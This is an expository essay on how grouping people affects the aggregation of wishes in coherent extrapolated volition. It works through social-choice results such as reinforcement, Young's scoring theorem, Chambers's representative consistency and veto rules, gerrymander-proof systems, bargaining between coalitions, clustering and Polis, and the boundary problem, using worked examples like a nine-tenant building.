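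The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related tendency in discussions of AI risk, where people stop trusting more and more agents, including other humans, to shape the universe according to the values those agents would hold on reflection. How justified this distrust is depends on how much people's reflective values differ, which surveys of their present values cannot measure.

### Extrapolating inside groups

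Dividing people into groups before extrapolation could change the wishes themselves. Yudkowsky says a model of humanity's volition should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions "alone in a padded cell". He wants the model to include the social forces that make people nicer, but it may leave out influences people would not want, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

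He does not discuss growing up inside groups, so its effect on wishes is an inference from his wording. To illustrate it with the nine tenants, suppose each tenant's wish about dogs is a number, positive if they are for dogs and negative if they are against, and that people who grow up together all end up at the average of their group's wishes.

| | Wishes now | After growing up with their floor | After growing up with the whole building |
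|---|---|---|---|
| First floor | +5, +5, −1 | +3 each | +⅓ each |
| Second floor | +1, +1, −5 | −1 each | +⅓ each |
| Third floor | +1, +1, −5 | −1 each | +⅓ each |
| Vote | 6–3 for dogs | 6–3 against | 9–0 for dogs |

In the middle column, every floor is unanimous and all the variation lies between floors. The floors pass both tests perfectly, and a size-weighted count by floor agrees with the pooled count of the extrapolated wishes. Yet the result is the opposite of what the tenants would reach if they grew up together. The unanimity result shows only that the grouping did no harm when the wishes were combined. The grouping may have changed the wishes before that.

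Averaging is a crude model of influence, since real people might resist being influenced or move past the average. But some proposals would divide people at this stage. Replying to Armstrong, one commenter suggested that the AI carry out a separate CEV for "each community of humans" instead of one for humanity. An objection in the same thread was that this would fix the division into communities "beyond any hope of revocation", even if people later learned something that made them reject that division.

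The commenter then developed the idea into a longer scheme, in which the AI would act for a group only where the group's present wishes and its extrapolated wishes overlap. This rule would stop the AI from banning dogs on behalf of the second floor, where two of the three tenants now want them. It offers some protection against wishes that the grouping created, but it ignores anything people would want only after learning more.

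### Like-minded and mixed discussion groups

Experiments on group discussion show how much it can matter who is grouped with whom, though they last hours or days instead of a lifetime. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups of people from the same city, and recorded their own views before and afterwards.

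After the discussions, people in Boulder were on average more liberal and people in Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of the same group also agreed more with one another. The groups would therefore have done better on both tests after talking than before. The averaging model cannot explain the whole change, because it would have left each group's average unchanged.

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, the organisers draw a random sample of the population and divide it into small groups whose members hold varied opinions. They give participants balanced briefings and a chance to question experts. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided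 them most sharply.

The contrast suggests that the people someone deliberates with affect which way their opinions move, but it does not isolate that effect. Deliberative polls also have moderators and prepared materials, and the Colorado experiment had no mixed groups for comparison. Opinions can also converge without judgment improving, since a mixed group can persuade a minority to give up a wish that it would have kept on reflection. Yudkowsky's phrase refers to humanity growing up together, which is closer to the mixed groups. If a procedure instead let individualists and collectivists grow up apart, each class might end up with a clear will of its own, partly because the procedure had separated them.

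## Choosing a rule that gives the same answer for every grouping

No rule for combining wishes can undo what happens to people who grow up in separate groups. But for any given set of wishes, a partition-independent rule produces the same result under every partition. Whether a rule has this property depends largely on what each group passes on. On the first floor of the building with nine tenants, two people want dogs and one does not, so the floor could pass on any of these:

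| What the floor passes on | First floor's report | Next step | Same result for every partition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winner | for dogs | majority of floors | no |
| Full counts | 2 for, 1 against | addition | yes |
| A score | +1 | addition | yes |
| An average with its size | 67% for, 3 people | size-weighted average | yes |
| A veto | someone objects | one objection anywhere blocks dogs | yes |

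### Counts and verdicts

Counts work because they add up to the same total however the voters are grouped. The floors' counts of 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3 add up to 4–5. Moving tenants between floors can change each floor's count but not the total, so dogs lose however the tenants are divided. Adding further layers of groups doesn't change the total either.

The floors' verdicts do not contain enough information to determine the pooled majority. Suppose one third-floor tenant came to want dogs, so that the floor's count became 1–2. The verdicts would still be two for and one against, but the pooled majority would now favour dogs by 5–4. A rule that uses only the verdicts must give the same answer before and after this change, so it will contradict the pooled majority in one of the two cases. Weighting the floors by size or requiring two thirds of them cannot help, because the verdicts and the sizes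 are the same in both cases.

The missing information takes little space. A group of a million people needs about 20 binary digits to report its count on one question, compared with one for its verdict. Rules that use more detail need longer reports. Counting every possible ranking soon becomes impractical as options are added, since three options have six rankings and ten have 3,628,800. Many rules need much less, such as the issue-wise majority, which needs only one total per question.

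Some quantities that are not sums can still be calculated from sums. For example, the variance of a set of numbers, a common measure of disagreement, is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. If each group reports its size, the sum of its members' numbers and the sum of their squares, anyone can calculate the variance for the whole population.

### When two groups choose the same option

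With three or more options, it seems reasonable to expect that if two separate groups both choose A, A also wins when they vote together. Social choice theorists call this condition reinforcement. A group whose vote ends in a tie counts as choosing every tied option, and the two groups together should choose exactly the options that both chose separately.

Majority votes between pairs of options can violate reinforcement. In this example, ACB means that a voter ranks A first, C second and B last.

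| | Rankings | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 ACB, 2 CBA, 2 BAC | 2–4 | 4–2 | 2–4 |
| Group 2 | 2 ABC, 1 BAC | 2–1 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Together | | 4–5 | 7–2 | 5–4 |

In group 1, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so the majorities form a cycle. If we rename A as C, C as B and B as A, we get the same six rankings, so a rule that treats all voters and all options alike must declare a three-way tie. In group 2, A beats both rivals, so A is the only option that both groups choose. Yet when all nine voters vote together, B beats A and C, each by 5–4.

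Group 1 ties overall, but the majorities within it still count when the groups merge. Four of its six members prefer B to A, and group 2's preference for A is too narrow to cancel this. B's only loss in group 1 was to C, and group 2 reverses it by voting unanimously for B over C.

Each column of pairwise counts in the table adds up to the same total however the population is divided, so B always wins if the groups pass on these counts. But an official who hears only that A tied for first in one group and won outright in the other would naturally announce A as the winner.

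Scoring rules give the same answer for every grouping. Each option gets points from each voter according to its position in that voter's ranking, and the option with the most points wins. The best-known example is the Borda count, which with three options gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
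| Together | 11 | 10 | 6 |

Group 1 adds the same amount to each option, so A stays first. More generally, an option with the highest total in each group must also have the highest combined total.

Peyton Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only rules that meet four conditions:

- The result does not depend on who cast which vote.
- The rule treats all options alike.
- The rule satisfies reinforcement.
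- If one group chooses only A, enough copies of that group will outweigh any other group.

Dropping the last condition adds only rules that use further scoring rules to break ties.

The theorem does not determine how many points each position should get, but in the example no choice of points can make B the sole winner. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, A gets 4 + 3s points and B gets 3 + 4s. A leads by 1 − s, so B can at best tie, when second place is worth as much as first. Anyone who wants the option that beats every other in direct votes to win must therefore give up reinforcement.

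A rule that produces whole rankings instead of winners can meet a version of the grouping requirement, in which any ranking that both groups choose must also be chosen when they are combined. Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that John Kemeny's method does this and also ranks first any candidate who beats every other one-on-one. The method picks the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. In group 1 this gives a tie between ACB, CBA and BAC, and in group 2 it gives ABC. The groups have no ranking in common, so the combined result, BAC, does not violate the requirement.

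Reinforcement also applies only when the groups agree. With two options, the Borda count is the same as majority voting, so, as in the building example, the result can depend on the grouping when floors disagree and pass on only their winners. A scoring rule is partition-independent only if the groups pass on their totals.

### Averages

When people have to choose a quantity, such as a budget, a group can pass on the average of its members' choices, but it must also pass on its size. In the earlier example with groups of 1, 1 and 13, support for a proposal was 100%, 100% and 0%. The plain average of these figures is 67%, but weighting them by size gives the correct 13%.

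Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, states the requirement as the condition that, for any group, replacing every member's number with the group's result must not change the result for the whole population. Chambers calls this representative consistency, because each member then counts as having voted for the group's representative choice.

The ordinary average meets this condition, and the Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem identifies the other averages that do. Suppose people's wishes are numbers between 0 and 1, and a rule combines any number of them into one. The theorem concerns five requirements:

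- If everyone gives the same number, that number is the result.
- It does not matter who gives which number.
- The rule satisfies the replacement condition.
- The result changes continuously with the numbers, without jumps.
- If some people raise their numbers and nobody lowers theirs, the result rises.

A rule meets all five if and only if it has the form

g⁻¹((g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ))/n),

where g is a continuous, strictly increasing function. In other words, the rule transforms each number, takes the ordinary average, and transforms the result back. Andrey Kolmogorov, Mitio Nagumo and Bruno de Finetti first proved versions of the theorem.

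For example, suppose three people want to spend 20%, 40% and 100% of a budget on a park. The ordinary average is 53%. If g squares each number, the average of the squares is (0.04 + 0.16 + 1)/3 = 0.4, and its square root is 63%. If the first two people form a group, their group's result is √0.1, or about 32%. Using that result for both of them gives (0.1 + 0.1 + 1)/3 = 0.4, so the overall result is still 63%. Both kinds of average give the same answer for every grouping, but people still have to choose between 53% and 63%.

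The median does not qualify, because it is the same as majority voting when there are only two possible numbers. If the tenants who want dogs also want a speed limit of 50 outside the building and the others want 20, the median of the floors' medians is 50, but the median of all nine tenants is 20.

### An average that imitates majority voting

Chambers shows that an average can come as close to majority voting as one likes without depending on the grouping, if we interpret the result as the probability of a yes. For the nine tenants, a suitable g rises steeply from 0 to 0.45 as x goes from 0 to 0.05, climbs slowly to 0.5 at x = 0.95, and rises steeply again to 1 at x = 1.

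Since four of the nine tenants want to allow dogs, the average of g is 4/9, and transforming it back gives a 4.9% chance of allowing them. If a fifth tenant agreed, the chance would be 95.6%, so the side with more votes nearly always wins.

Counting by floor gives the same 4.9%. The first two floors each report a probability of 96.7%, and the third reports 0. These reports are close to yes-or-no verdicts, but the difference between 96.7% and 100% reflects each floor's margin. Rounding 96.7% up to 100% would raise the final chance of allowing dogs from 4.9% to 96.7%, and grouping by floor would again reverse the result.

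Chambers points out that if everyone in a district prefers a definite yes or a definite no, it may be hard to find a representative who will argue for a 96.7% chance of one of those outcomes. The approximation also needs a steeper function for larger populations, because their closest possible vote is nearer to an even split.

The method does not extend naturally to three or more options. Chambers cites a theorem by Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai about rules that divide shares, such as seats or probabilities, among the options. If an option's share depends only on the support for that option and never falls when that support rises, the ordinary average is the only rule that treats people alike and respects unanimity.

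Ordinary averages also reward exaggeration. Suppose four people want to spend 40% of the budget on a park and a fifth wants to spend 60%. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 44%. If the fifth person asks for 100% instead, the average rises to 52%, which is closer to the 60% that person wants. Using the median would remove this incentive, but its result depends on how people are grouped.

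### Why verdicts lead to vetoes

Nermuth's theorem on yes-or-no answers implies that when groups report only their verdicts, only veto rules give the same answer for every grouping. A short argument leads to the same conclusion for any rule that works for any number of people, follows unanimous votes, treats everyone alike and satisfies the replacement condition.

When two people disagree, the rule must give either yes or no. If it gives no, then one person who answers no outweighs four who answer yes. Grouping the opponent with one supporter produces a group decision of no, so both now count as answering no. Grouping one of them with another supporter changes that supporter's answer to no as well. After two more steps, all five answers are no, and the replacement condition guarantees that none of the steps changed the result. The same argument works for any number of supporters.

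Chambers (2007) proved in *Consistent representative democracy* that, for any finite number of options, the only rules that respect unanimity, treat people alike and give the same result directly and through groups are what he calls partial priority rules. Under these rules, some options rank above others, and anyone who votes for an option vetoes those ranked below it.

For example, suppose a town can build a bridge, build a tunnel or do nothing, and "do nothing" has priority over both projects. If everyone wants the bridge, the town builds it. If some people want the bridge and others the tunnel, it does nothing. Dividing people into groups cannot change this, because any disagreement, whether inside a group or between groups, makes the town do nothing.

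Chambers's earlier paper explains why averages are an exception. When people split their votes between any two options, with some voting for each, a rule that meets the three conditions either gives the same result whatever the proportions or gives a different result for every proportion. There are infinitely many proportions, so a rule that chooses from a finite list of options must always give the same result. An average can give a different result for each proportion because it can take infinitely many values.

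When wishes are numbers, a target rule works somewhat like a veto and removes the incentive to exaggerate. William Thomson introduced this type of rule, which starts from a fixed target, such as 20°C for a shared heating system. If some people want it warmer and others colder, the temperature stays at 20°C. If everyone wants it warmer, it rises to the lowest temperature that anyone requested. Requests for 22, 24 and 25 give 22, but a fourth person who asks for 18 brings it back to 20. A person who wants 24 gains nothing by asking for 30, and the result is the same however people are grouped. But anyone who asks for 20 or less can stop everyone else from raising the temperature.

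### Gerrymander-proof rules

Chambers assumes that every group uses the same rule and that a group's verdict counts once for each member. Might a more flexible system do better? Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, allow groups to use different rules. Their assumptions are as follows:

- There are at least three voters and at least two groups, and both numbers are fixed, with more voters than groups.
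- Each voter names one candidate.
- Groups may be of any size, as long as none is empty.
- A group's winner depends only on its own members and their votes.
- The second step uses only the winners' names and ignores the groups' sizes and margins.

A system is gerrymander-proof if regrouping the voters never changes the final winner. Majority voting fails this test, as in the nine-tenant building, where swapping two flats changed the final winner.

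Bervoets and Merlin add the condition that a unanimous group always elects the candidate its members chose. They prove that a gerrymander-proof system must then either elect the same candidate whatever the votes, or make every voter pivotal. A voter is pivotal if they alone could change the winner of some unanimous vote by voting differently. The new winner may be a third candidate instead of the one they switched to.

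With two candidates, only four systems remain besides those in which the same candidate always wins. In two of them, a candidate needs every vote to win, and otherwise the rival wins. In the other two, perversely, a candidate wins only if everybody votes for the rival. These two are allowed because the added condition requires unanimous votes to be respected within groups but not at the second step. If the condition applies only to groups of one person, odd-or-even rules like Nermuth's also become possible.

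Bervoets and Merlin show that a system is gerrymander-proof whenever no single voter can change the result by moving, because any regrouping is a series of such moves. Requiring the result to withstand large coordinated movements of voters is therefore no stricter than requiring it to withstand every single move.

A more serious limitation, as they acknowledge, is that they allow very unequal groups, whereas real electoral districts must often have similar populations. Their result for two candidates still holds when every group has exactly two members, but their proof does not extend to larger groups of equal size. In *On Avoiding Vote Swapping*, Bervoets and Merlin study a restricted form of regrouping in which two voters from different districts exchange votes to defeat a candidate they both dislike. Supporters of Ralph Nader proposed such exchanges in the 2000 American presidential election.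 Preventing even this manipulation requires giving voters or candidates unreasonable power.

### The price of partition independence

Giving everyone a veto blocks more proposals as the population grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, 100 people will all accept it 37% of the time, but 1,000 people will all accept it only 0.004% of the time. Among the world's 8.3 billion people, a proposal acceptable to all but one in a million would have about 8,300 opponents, any one of whom could block it.

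Requiring a minimum number of objectors would make it harder to block a proposal, but the groups would again have to report how many people object. Suppose a proposal fails if at least 100 people object, and two groups each contain 60 objectors. Neither group reaches 100 alone, but together they have 120.

Counts, scores and size-weighted averages avoid this kind of blocking, but the groups then only organise the addition, like polling stations that send their totals to a central office. A majority within a region gets no extra weight, so the region cannot be used to protect a local minority from a national majority. If the groups were created to provide that protection, partition independence removes the benefit along with the risk.

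### Bargaining between groups

Groups can also bargain. In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, measured against what each would get without an agreement. Under this rule, if three people in equal positions divide a sum of money, each gets a third.

Now suppose two of them merge and bargain as one party. The two parties split equally, so the pair's combined share falls from two thirds to half, or a quarter each. John Harsanyi described this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. Forming a group helped three people in the vote on the bridge, the library and the car ban, but here it hurts the two who merge and benefits the person left out.

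Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues published a solution for bargaining between groups in 2004 that accepts the paradox. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, give its formula. Each person's gain enters Nash's product with an exponent of 1/c, where c is the size of their group. For the pair and the third person, the product is

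x₁^(1/2) × x₂^(1/2) × x₃,

which is largest when the shares are in proportion to the exponents. That gives ¼, ¼ and ½.

With p groups, each person in a group of c people gets 1/(p × c) of the money. If fifteen people form groups of 1, 1 and 13, the two people on their own get a third each, and each of the thirteen gets 1/39, or about 2.6%. As in voting, the grouping has no effect if everyone is in one group or each person is in a separate group, since the formula then gives everyone 1/15.

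Bergantiños and colleagues show that five other published solutions give the same result as this one in such bargaining problems. They also prove that several sets of conditions lead to it. One of these conditions is that all groups receive the same total when they divide a fixed sum, whatever their sizes. Someone who believes that people, not groups, have equal claims would reject that condition.

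Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least 0. Applied to a pair facing one other person, with equal sharing within the pair, different values of α give these shares:

| α | The pair together | Each member | The third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
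| ½ | 58.6% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 20% |

At α = 0, the shares are those of Chae and Heidhues. At α = 1, each group's power is proportional to its membership, so the grouping has no effect. People lose power by merging when α is below 1 and gain power when it is above 1.

The Harsanyi paradox arises because two people who merge bargain as one party instead of two. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, studies a procedure in which all players keep the same chance to make proposals after joining a coalition, which amounts to weighting coalitions by size. The paradox then disappears in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one within it.

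The loss from merging matters less if people cannot leave their groups. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, an earlier version of the paper by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, gives the example of countries, seen as coalitions of local governments, that negotiate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Even when groups are fixed and cannot merge, there is still the question of whether people in large countries should get less. The designers of a bargaining parliament like the one Bostrom suggested would have to answer it too.

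### A toy coherence score

A simple invented score can represent Yudkowsky's ideas that opposition should count for more than support and muddled wishes for less. Multiply the strength of each person's wish by its clarity, which runs from 0 for complete muddle to 1 for none. Add up the results separately for supporters and opponents, and let

score = support − 2 × opposition.

The AI acts if the score is positive and otherwise does nothing. Suppose 60 people out of 100 support something with strength 1 and clarity 0.25, 10 people oppose it with strength 2 and full clarity, and the other 30 have no wish either way. Support is 15 and opposition is 20. Opposition counts double, so the score is 15 − 40 = −25, and the AI does nothing, as the minority wishes.

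If groups pass on their totals, the score is the same for every grouping, because support and opposition are both sums. If they pass on verdicts, the result can be wrong in either direction. In the following two populations of forty, every wish has full strength and clarity.

| | Population 1: for–against | Score | Population 2: for–against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7–3 | +1 | 10–0 | +10 |
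| Group B | 7–3 | +1 | 10–0 | +10 |
| Group C | 7–3 | +1 | 6–4 | −2 |
| Group D | 0–10 | −20 | 6–4 | −2 |
| Total | 21–19 | −17 | 32–8 | +16 |

In population 1, the total score is −17, so the AI should do nothing. But three groups have positive scores and one has a negative score. Applying the same formula to these group verdicts gives 3 − 2 × 1 = +1, so the AI acts on the wishes of only 52.5% of people. In population 2, 80% of people want the action and the total score is +16, so the AI should act. But two groups are for and two against, which gives 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, so it does nothing. Treating groups with negative scores as abstaining would correct the error in population 2 but not the one in population 1.

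A group could pass on its score as a single number, because scores can also be added across groups. But if it passes on support and opposition separately, anyone can check how much the result depends on counting opposition double. In population 2, the AI would act as long as opposition had less than four times the weight of support.

Adding up strengths only works if someone can compare how strongly different people feel, and a few people with extreme wishes could dominate the sum. One remedy is to limit contributions, but the limit has to apply to each person rather than each group. In population 1, a limit of 2 points per person changes nothing, because each supporter contributes +1 and each opponent −2. If the limit applied to each group's total instead, group D's −20 would shrink to −2, the sum would be +1, and the AI would act.

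## Justifying a grouping and reporting how much depends on it

A partition-independent rule gives the same result however the population is divided, but some people want groups to matter, for instance so that a national majority cannot always overrule a region. They need to justify using those groups instead of others and explain why a group's verdict should replace the wishes of its outvoted members.

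### Bodies that already make decisions

Some groups already decide and act together. A regional council has voting rules, a budget and staff, so a count of councils records decisions that the councils made. Counting by age band implies a joint decision by people who never made one. The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above their individual members. A body's view can therefore differ from its members' views. In the breach-of-contract example, a court that must derive its verdict from the majority's finding on each issue holds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges would not.

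A company that closes a factory against its employees' wishes is still an agent, but a body that can act against the views of most of its members is a poor guide to what they want. The philosopher Leo Townsend asks who creates such agents, since Pettit holds that they are "made, not born". If a colonial government drew a region's borders, the result of a count by region depends partly on that government's choice.

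Group agency also rarely gives a partition, because a person can belong to several organisations, such as a church, a company and a state, or to none. The LessWrong commenter's classes are not group agents, because no body makes decisions for all men or all individualists.

### Groups that people identify with

If people think of themselves above all as members of a region or a people, grouping them that way seems to respect how they see themselves. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) discusses a similar "communitarian" view about who should vote together. This view takes the community as given, whether it arose from a past decision, a shared history or an accident, and applies democratic principles only within it.

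Goodin objects that this leaves no democratic grounds for criticising a community's boundaries. He argues that it would imply that demanding votes for workers, women, African Americans or Aboriginal Australians in the name of democracy was a mistake. It would also imply that a community in which one person in a thousand could vote was no less democratic than one in which every adult could.

The objection also applies to groups within a population. If most people in a region identify with it and a minority does not, a count by region puts that minority in a bloc it never chose. Identification can also change quickly, as the African surveys before close elections showed, so the groups could depend on when the survey is taken.

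### Groups with a shared stake

Another possibility is to group people by how a decision would affect them. A new motorway, for example, affects people along the route, drivers and taxpayers differently. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) describes the intuition behind the principle, which is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

Having a stake in a decision is a reason to count someone, but not to merge people with similar stakes into one bloc. Arrhenius reports in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that only residents of the city of Stockholm could vote in a local referendum on congestion charges, and that many people argued suburban commuters should have had a vote too. A congestion charge costs commuters money but may shorten their journeys, so they can easily disagree about it, and the argument for letting them vote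 doesn't justify giving them a single collective verdict.

Stakes also differ in size. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* distinguishes between giving everyone affected an equal say and giving them influence in proportion to their stakes, and finds that the second fits better if democracy is a method of aggregating interests. But individual weights can make influence proportional without groups. In the earlier example, a weight of 10 protected the tenant with a severe allergy, who would lose by eight to one as a separate group of one in a size-weighted count.

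### Groups found by clustering

Clustering methods use data to group similar people, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023) proposes clustering for large groups, such as a country's population. The method divides people into clusters with similar opinions, gives each cluster a representative opinion, and then seeks a consensus among those representative opinions. This is meant to speed up agreement, which can be slow when opinions vary widely.

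A common method, k-means, starts by picking k people at random as the centres of k groups. It assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. *On the stability of the Brazilian presidential regime* (2020), which used k-means to group members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies by their votes, notes that the method takes the number of groups as an input rather than finding it.

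The result therefore depends on the number of clusters as well as on the variables. Suppose the nine tenants have these ages and have lived in the building for these numbers of years:

| Floor | Dogs | Ages | Years in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | for | 30, 31 | 1, 2 |
| First | against | 32 | 11 |
| Second | for | 60, 61 | 3, 12 |
| Second | against | 62 | 13 |
| Third | against | 70, 71, 72 | 31, 32, 33 |

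The best groups by the k-means standard are those with the smallest total squared distance between people and their group's centre. Size-weighted counts of these groups give the following results:

| Variable | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | against, 6–3 | for, 6–3 |
| Years in the building | for, 6–3 | against, 6–3 |

Dividing the tenants into three groups by age gives the three floors, which reverse the pooled majority. With two groups, the tenants in their sixties join those in their seventies, and this group of six opposes dogs by four to two. If the tenants are grouped by years in the building instead, the six newest favour dogs by four to two as one group, but if they are split into two groups of three, only the newest three do.

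Anyone who uses both variables together must still decide how much a year of residence counts compared with a year of age. If they count equally, the best three groups are the floors and dogs win, but if a year of residence counts ten times as much, the best three groups are those based on residence and dogs lose.

In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) argues that the "true" clusters depend on the purpose of the clustering. Marx defined social classes by who owned the means of production, but one could also define them by occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. Reality still limits which groups researchers can find, so Hennig does not consider all clusterings equally good. He wants researchers to state what kind of clusters they are looking for and why.

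Some groups appear under several methods. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) found that three different algorithms gave consistent results on real and simulated data. This makes it less likely that the groups were a product of one algorithm. But if a survey contains the wrong questions, different algorithms can agree on groups that have little to do with the decision.

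### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis, an online consultation tool that governments have used in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere, applies clustering to political opinions. Participants agree or disagree with short statements, or pass, and the software groups people with similar answers. Anthropic has used it with about a thousand American adults to draft principles for a language model.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations. Polis always forms between two and five groups, so it cannot produce a single group even if nearly everybody thinks alike. Each update also starts from the previous grouping, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups for 112 consultations from the final votes alone. His number matched the published one in 70 cases, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. He does not claim that his numbers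 are more correct.

The organisers also influence which opinions the software uses. They wrote a median of 23 statements before each consultation opened, and the clustering ignores any statements they later reject. Yet facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis after a consultation closes, with explicit priorities. They would need to set those priorities before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose the analysis that gives the groups they prefer.

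Clustering people only by their answers to the question they are deciding cannot reverse the result of a size-weighted count, because both clusters are then unanimous. Clustering can reverse the result only if it uses other information about people, and someone has to justify using that information.

### Groups drawn at random

Drawing groups at random prevents anyone from choosing them to favour an outcome. Deliberative polls do this to mix people for discussion. But when the aim is to combine wishes, the members of a random group share nothing that could justify following the groups' verdict instead of the pooled majority. Another draw might also give a different answer. If fifteen people are divided eight to seven and split at random into five groups of three, the minority wins most of the groups 29.4% of the time. Random groupings are more useful as a comparison for groups chosen for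 another reason.

### Does pooling avoid the choice?

Counting everybody together to avoid these difficulties still requires someone to decide who "everybody" is. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), calls this the problem of constituting the demos, the body of people entitled to decide. Others call it the boundary problem.

Arrhenius uses the Good Friday Agreement to show that people who sincerely want a democratic decision can still disagree about whose votes to pool. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the agreement in referendums, while the British government represented people in Great Britain. A unionist might have preferred a referendum in the whole United Kingdom or in Northern Ireland alone, but an Irish nationalist could have called either boundary a kind of gerrymandering.

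A referendum on who may vote would need its own electorate, which would need another referendum, and so on. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that a decision can be democratic even if its rules are not the result of an earlier vote. For example, if a monarch sets fair rules for debate and voting just before giving up power, and the people then use them to reach a unanimous decision, that decision is democratic. To settle who belongs to the demos, one can ask why democracy is valuable, but people who value it for different reasons may reach different answers.

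Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. This leads to a single worldwide electorate. He argues that including unaffected people is harmless, because they would vote at random and not change the outcome.

Random votes cancel out on average, but they can still decide the result of a single ballot. Suppose 1,000 people are affected by a proposal and favour it by 600 to 400, while a million unaffected people vote by tossing coins. The affected people give the proposal a lead of 200 votes, but the margin among the coin-tossers has a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000 votes. The proposal would therefore fail about 42% of the time. This problem would be solved if the unaffected people abstained, but a worldwide count would still leave out future generations, who cannot vote yet.

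Pooled and grouped counts both require a choice about whom to include, and a grouped count also requires a choice about how to divide them. The problem of deciding whom to include, known as the boundary problem, weakens the claim that pooling is neutral, but it does not show that grouping is any better. Once people agree on whom to include, the pooled result is a useful reference point because it does not depend on how they are divided.

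### A procedure for checking the result

Someone who reports a grouped result can show how much it depends on the grouping as follows:

1. Before seeing any answers, write down the question, who counts, and the rule, including how much weight each group has.
2. List the groupings to test, with a reason for each, also before seeing the answers.
3. Compute the pooled result.
4. Compute the result for every grouping on the list.
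5. Compare each of them with random groupings into groups of the same sizes.
6. Report which listed groupings reverse the pooled result, and what share of the random ones do.

The list of groupings has to come first because anyone who tries enough of them will probably find one that gives the answer they want. If each random grouping has a 5.4% chance of reversing the result, the chance that at least one of ten independent groupings reverses it is 1 − 0.946¹⁰, or about 43%.

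If the list includes clusters, it should cover several defensible ways of forming them. *Longitudinal Learner Participation Profiling in Online Learning* (2026), a study of online students, combined 16 clusterings from four algorithms and four representations of the data. For each record, it calculated the share of clusterings that agreed with the final classification. Someone combining wishes could report how many clusterings led to the same decision.

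### Fifteen people, 1,401,400 groupings

In the example of fifteen people in five regions, suppose that region is on the list because the regions would have to carry out the proposal, and age because young people would live with it longest. The rule is a size-weighted count. As before, six people want the proposal and nine do not.

The number of ways to divide fifteen people into five groups of three is

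15!/((3!)⁵ × 5!) = 1,401,400.

Dividing by 3! for each group ignores the order of its members, and dividing by 5! ignores the order of the groups.

The six people who want yes win only if they split into three pairs, each grouped with one opponent. There are 15 ways to form the pairs and 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to assign an opponent to each. The remaining six opponents can form two groups in 10 ways. The result therefore reverses in 15 × 504 × 10 = 75,600 groupings, or 5.4% of the total.

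If the pooled result were eight to seven, the minority of seven could win in two ways:

- Three groups contain two of them each, and a fourth contains the remaining one: 7 × 15 × (8 × 7 × 6) × 10 = 352,800 groupings.
- One group consists of three of them, and two other groups contain two each: 35 × 3 × (8 × 7) × 10 = 58,800 groupings.

Together these make 411,600 reversals, or 29.4%.

The age bands need a separate comparison, since they are three groups of five. There are 126,126 such groupings, of which 7,560 (6.0%) reverse a nine-to-six majority. The report for the fifteen people would then look like this:

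| Count | Yes–no | Result | Random groupings of the same sizes that reverse the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 6–9 | no | – |
| Five regions | 9–6 | yes | 5.4% |
| Three age bands | 0–15 | no | 6.0% |

For larger populations, a computer can draw random groupings instead of counting them all. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of 5.4% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

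### What a low share means

The 5.4% figure means that few groupings of this size reverse the result. It does not mean that the regional result is illegitimate or has a 5.4% chance of being wrong. Regions exist for reasons unrelated to the vote. People who live near each other also often think alike, and random groups do not reproduce this pattern.

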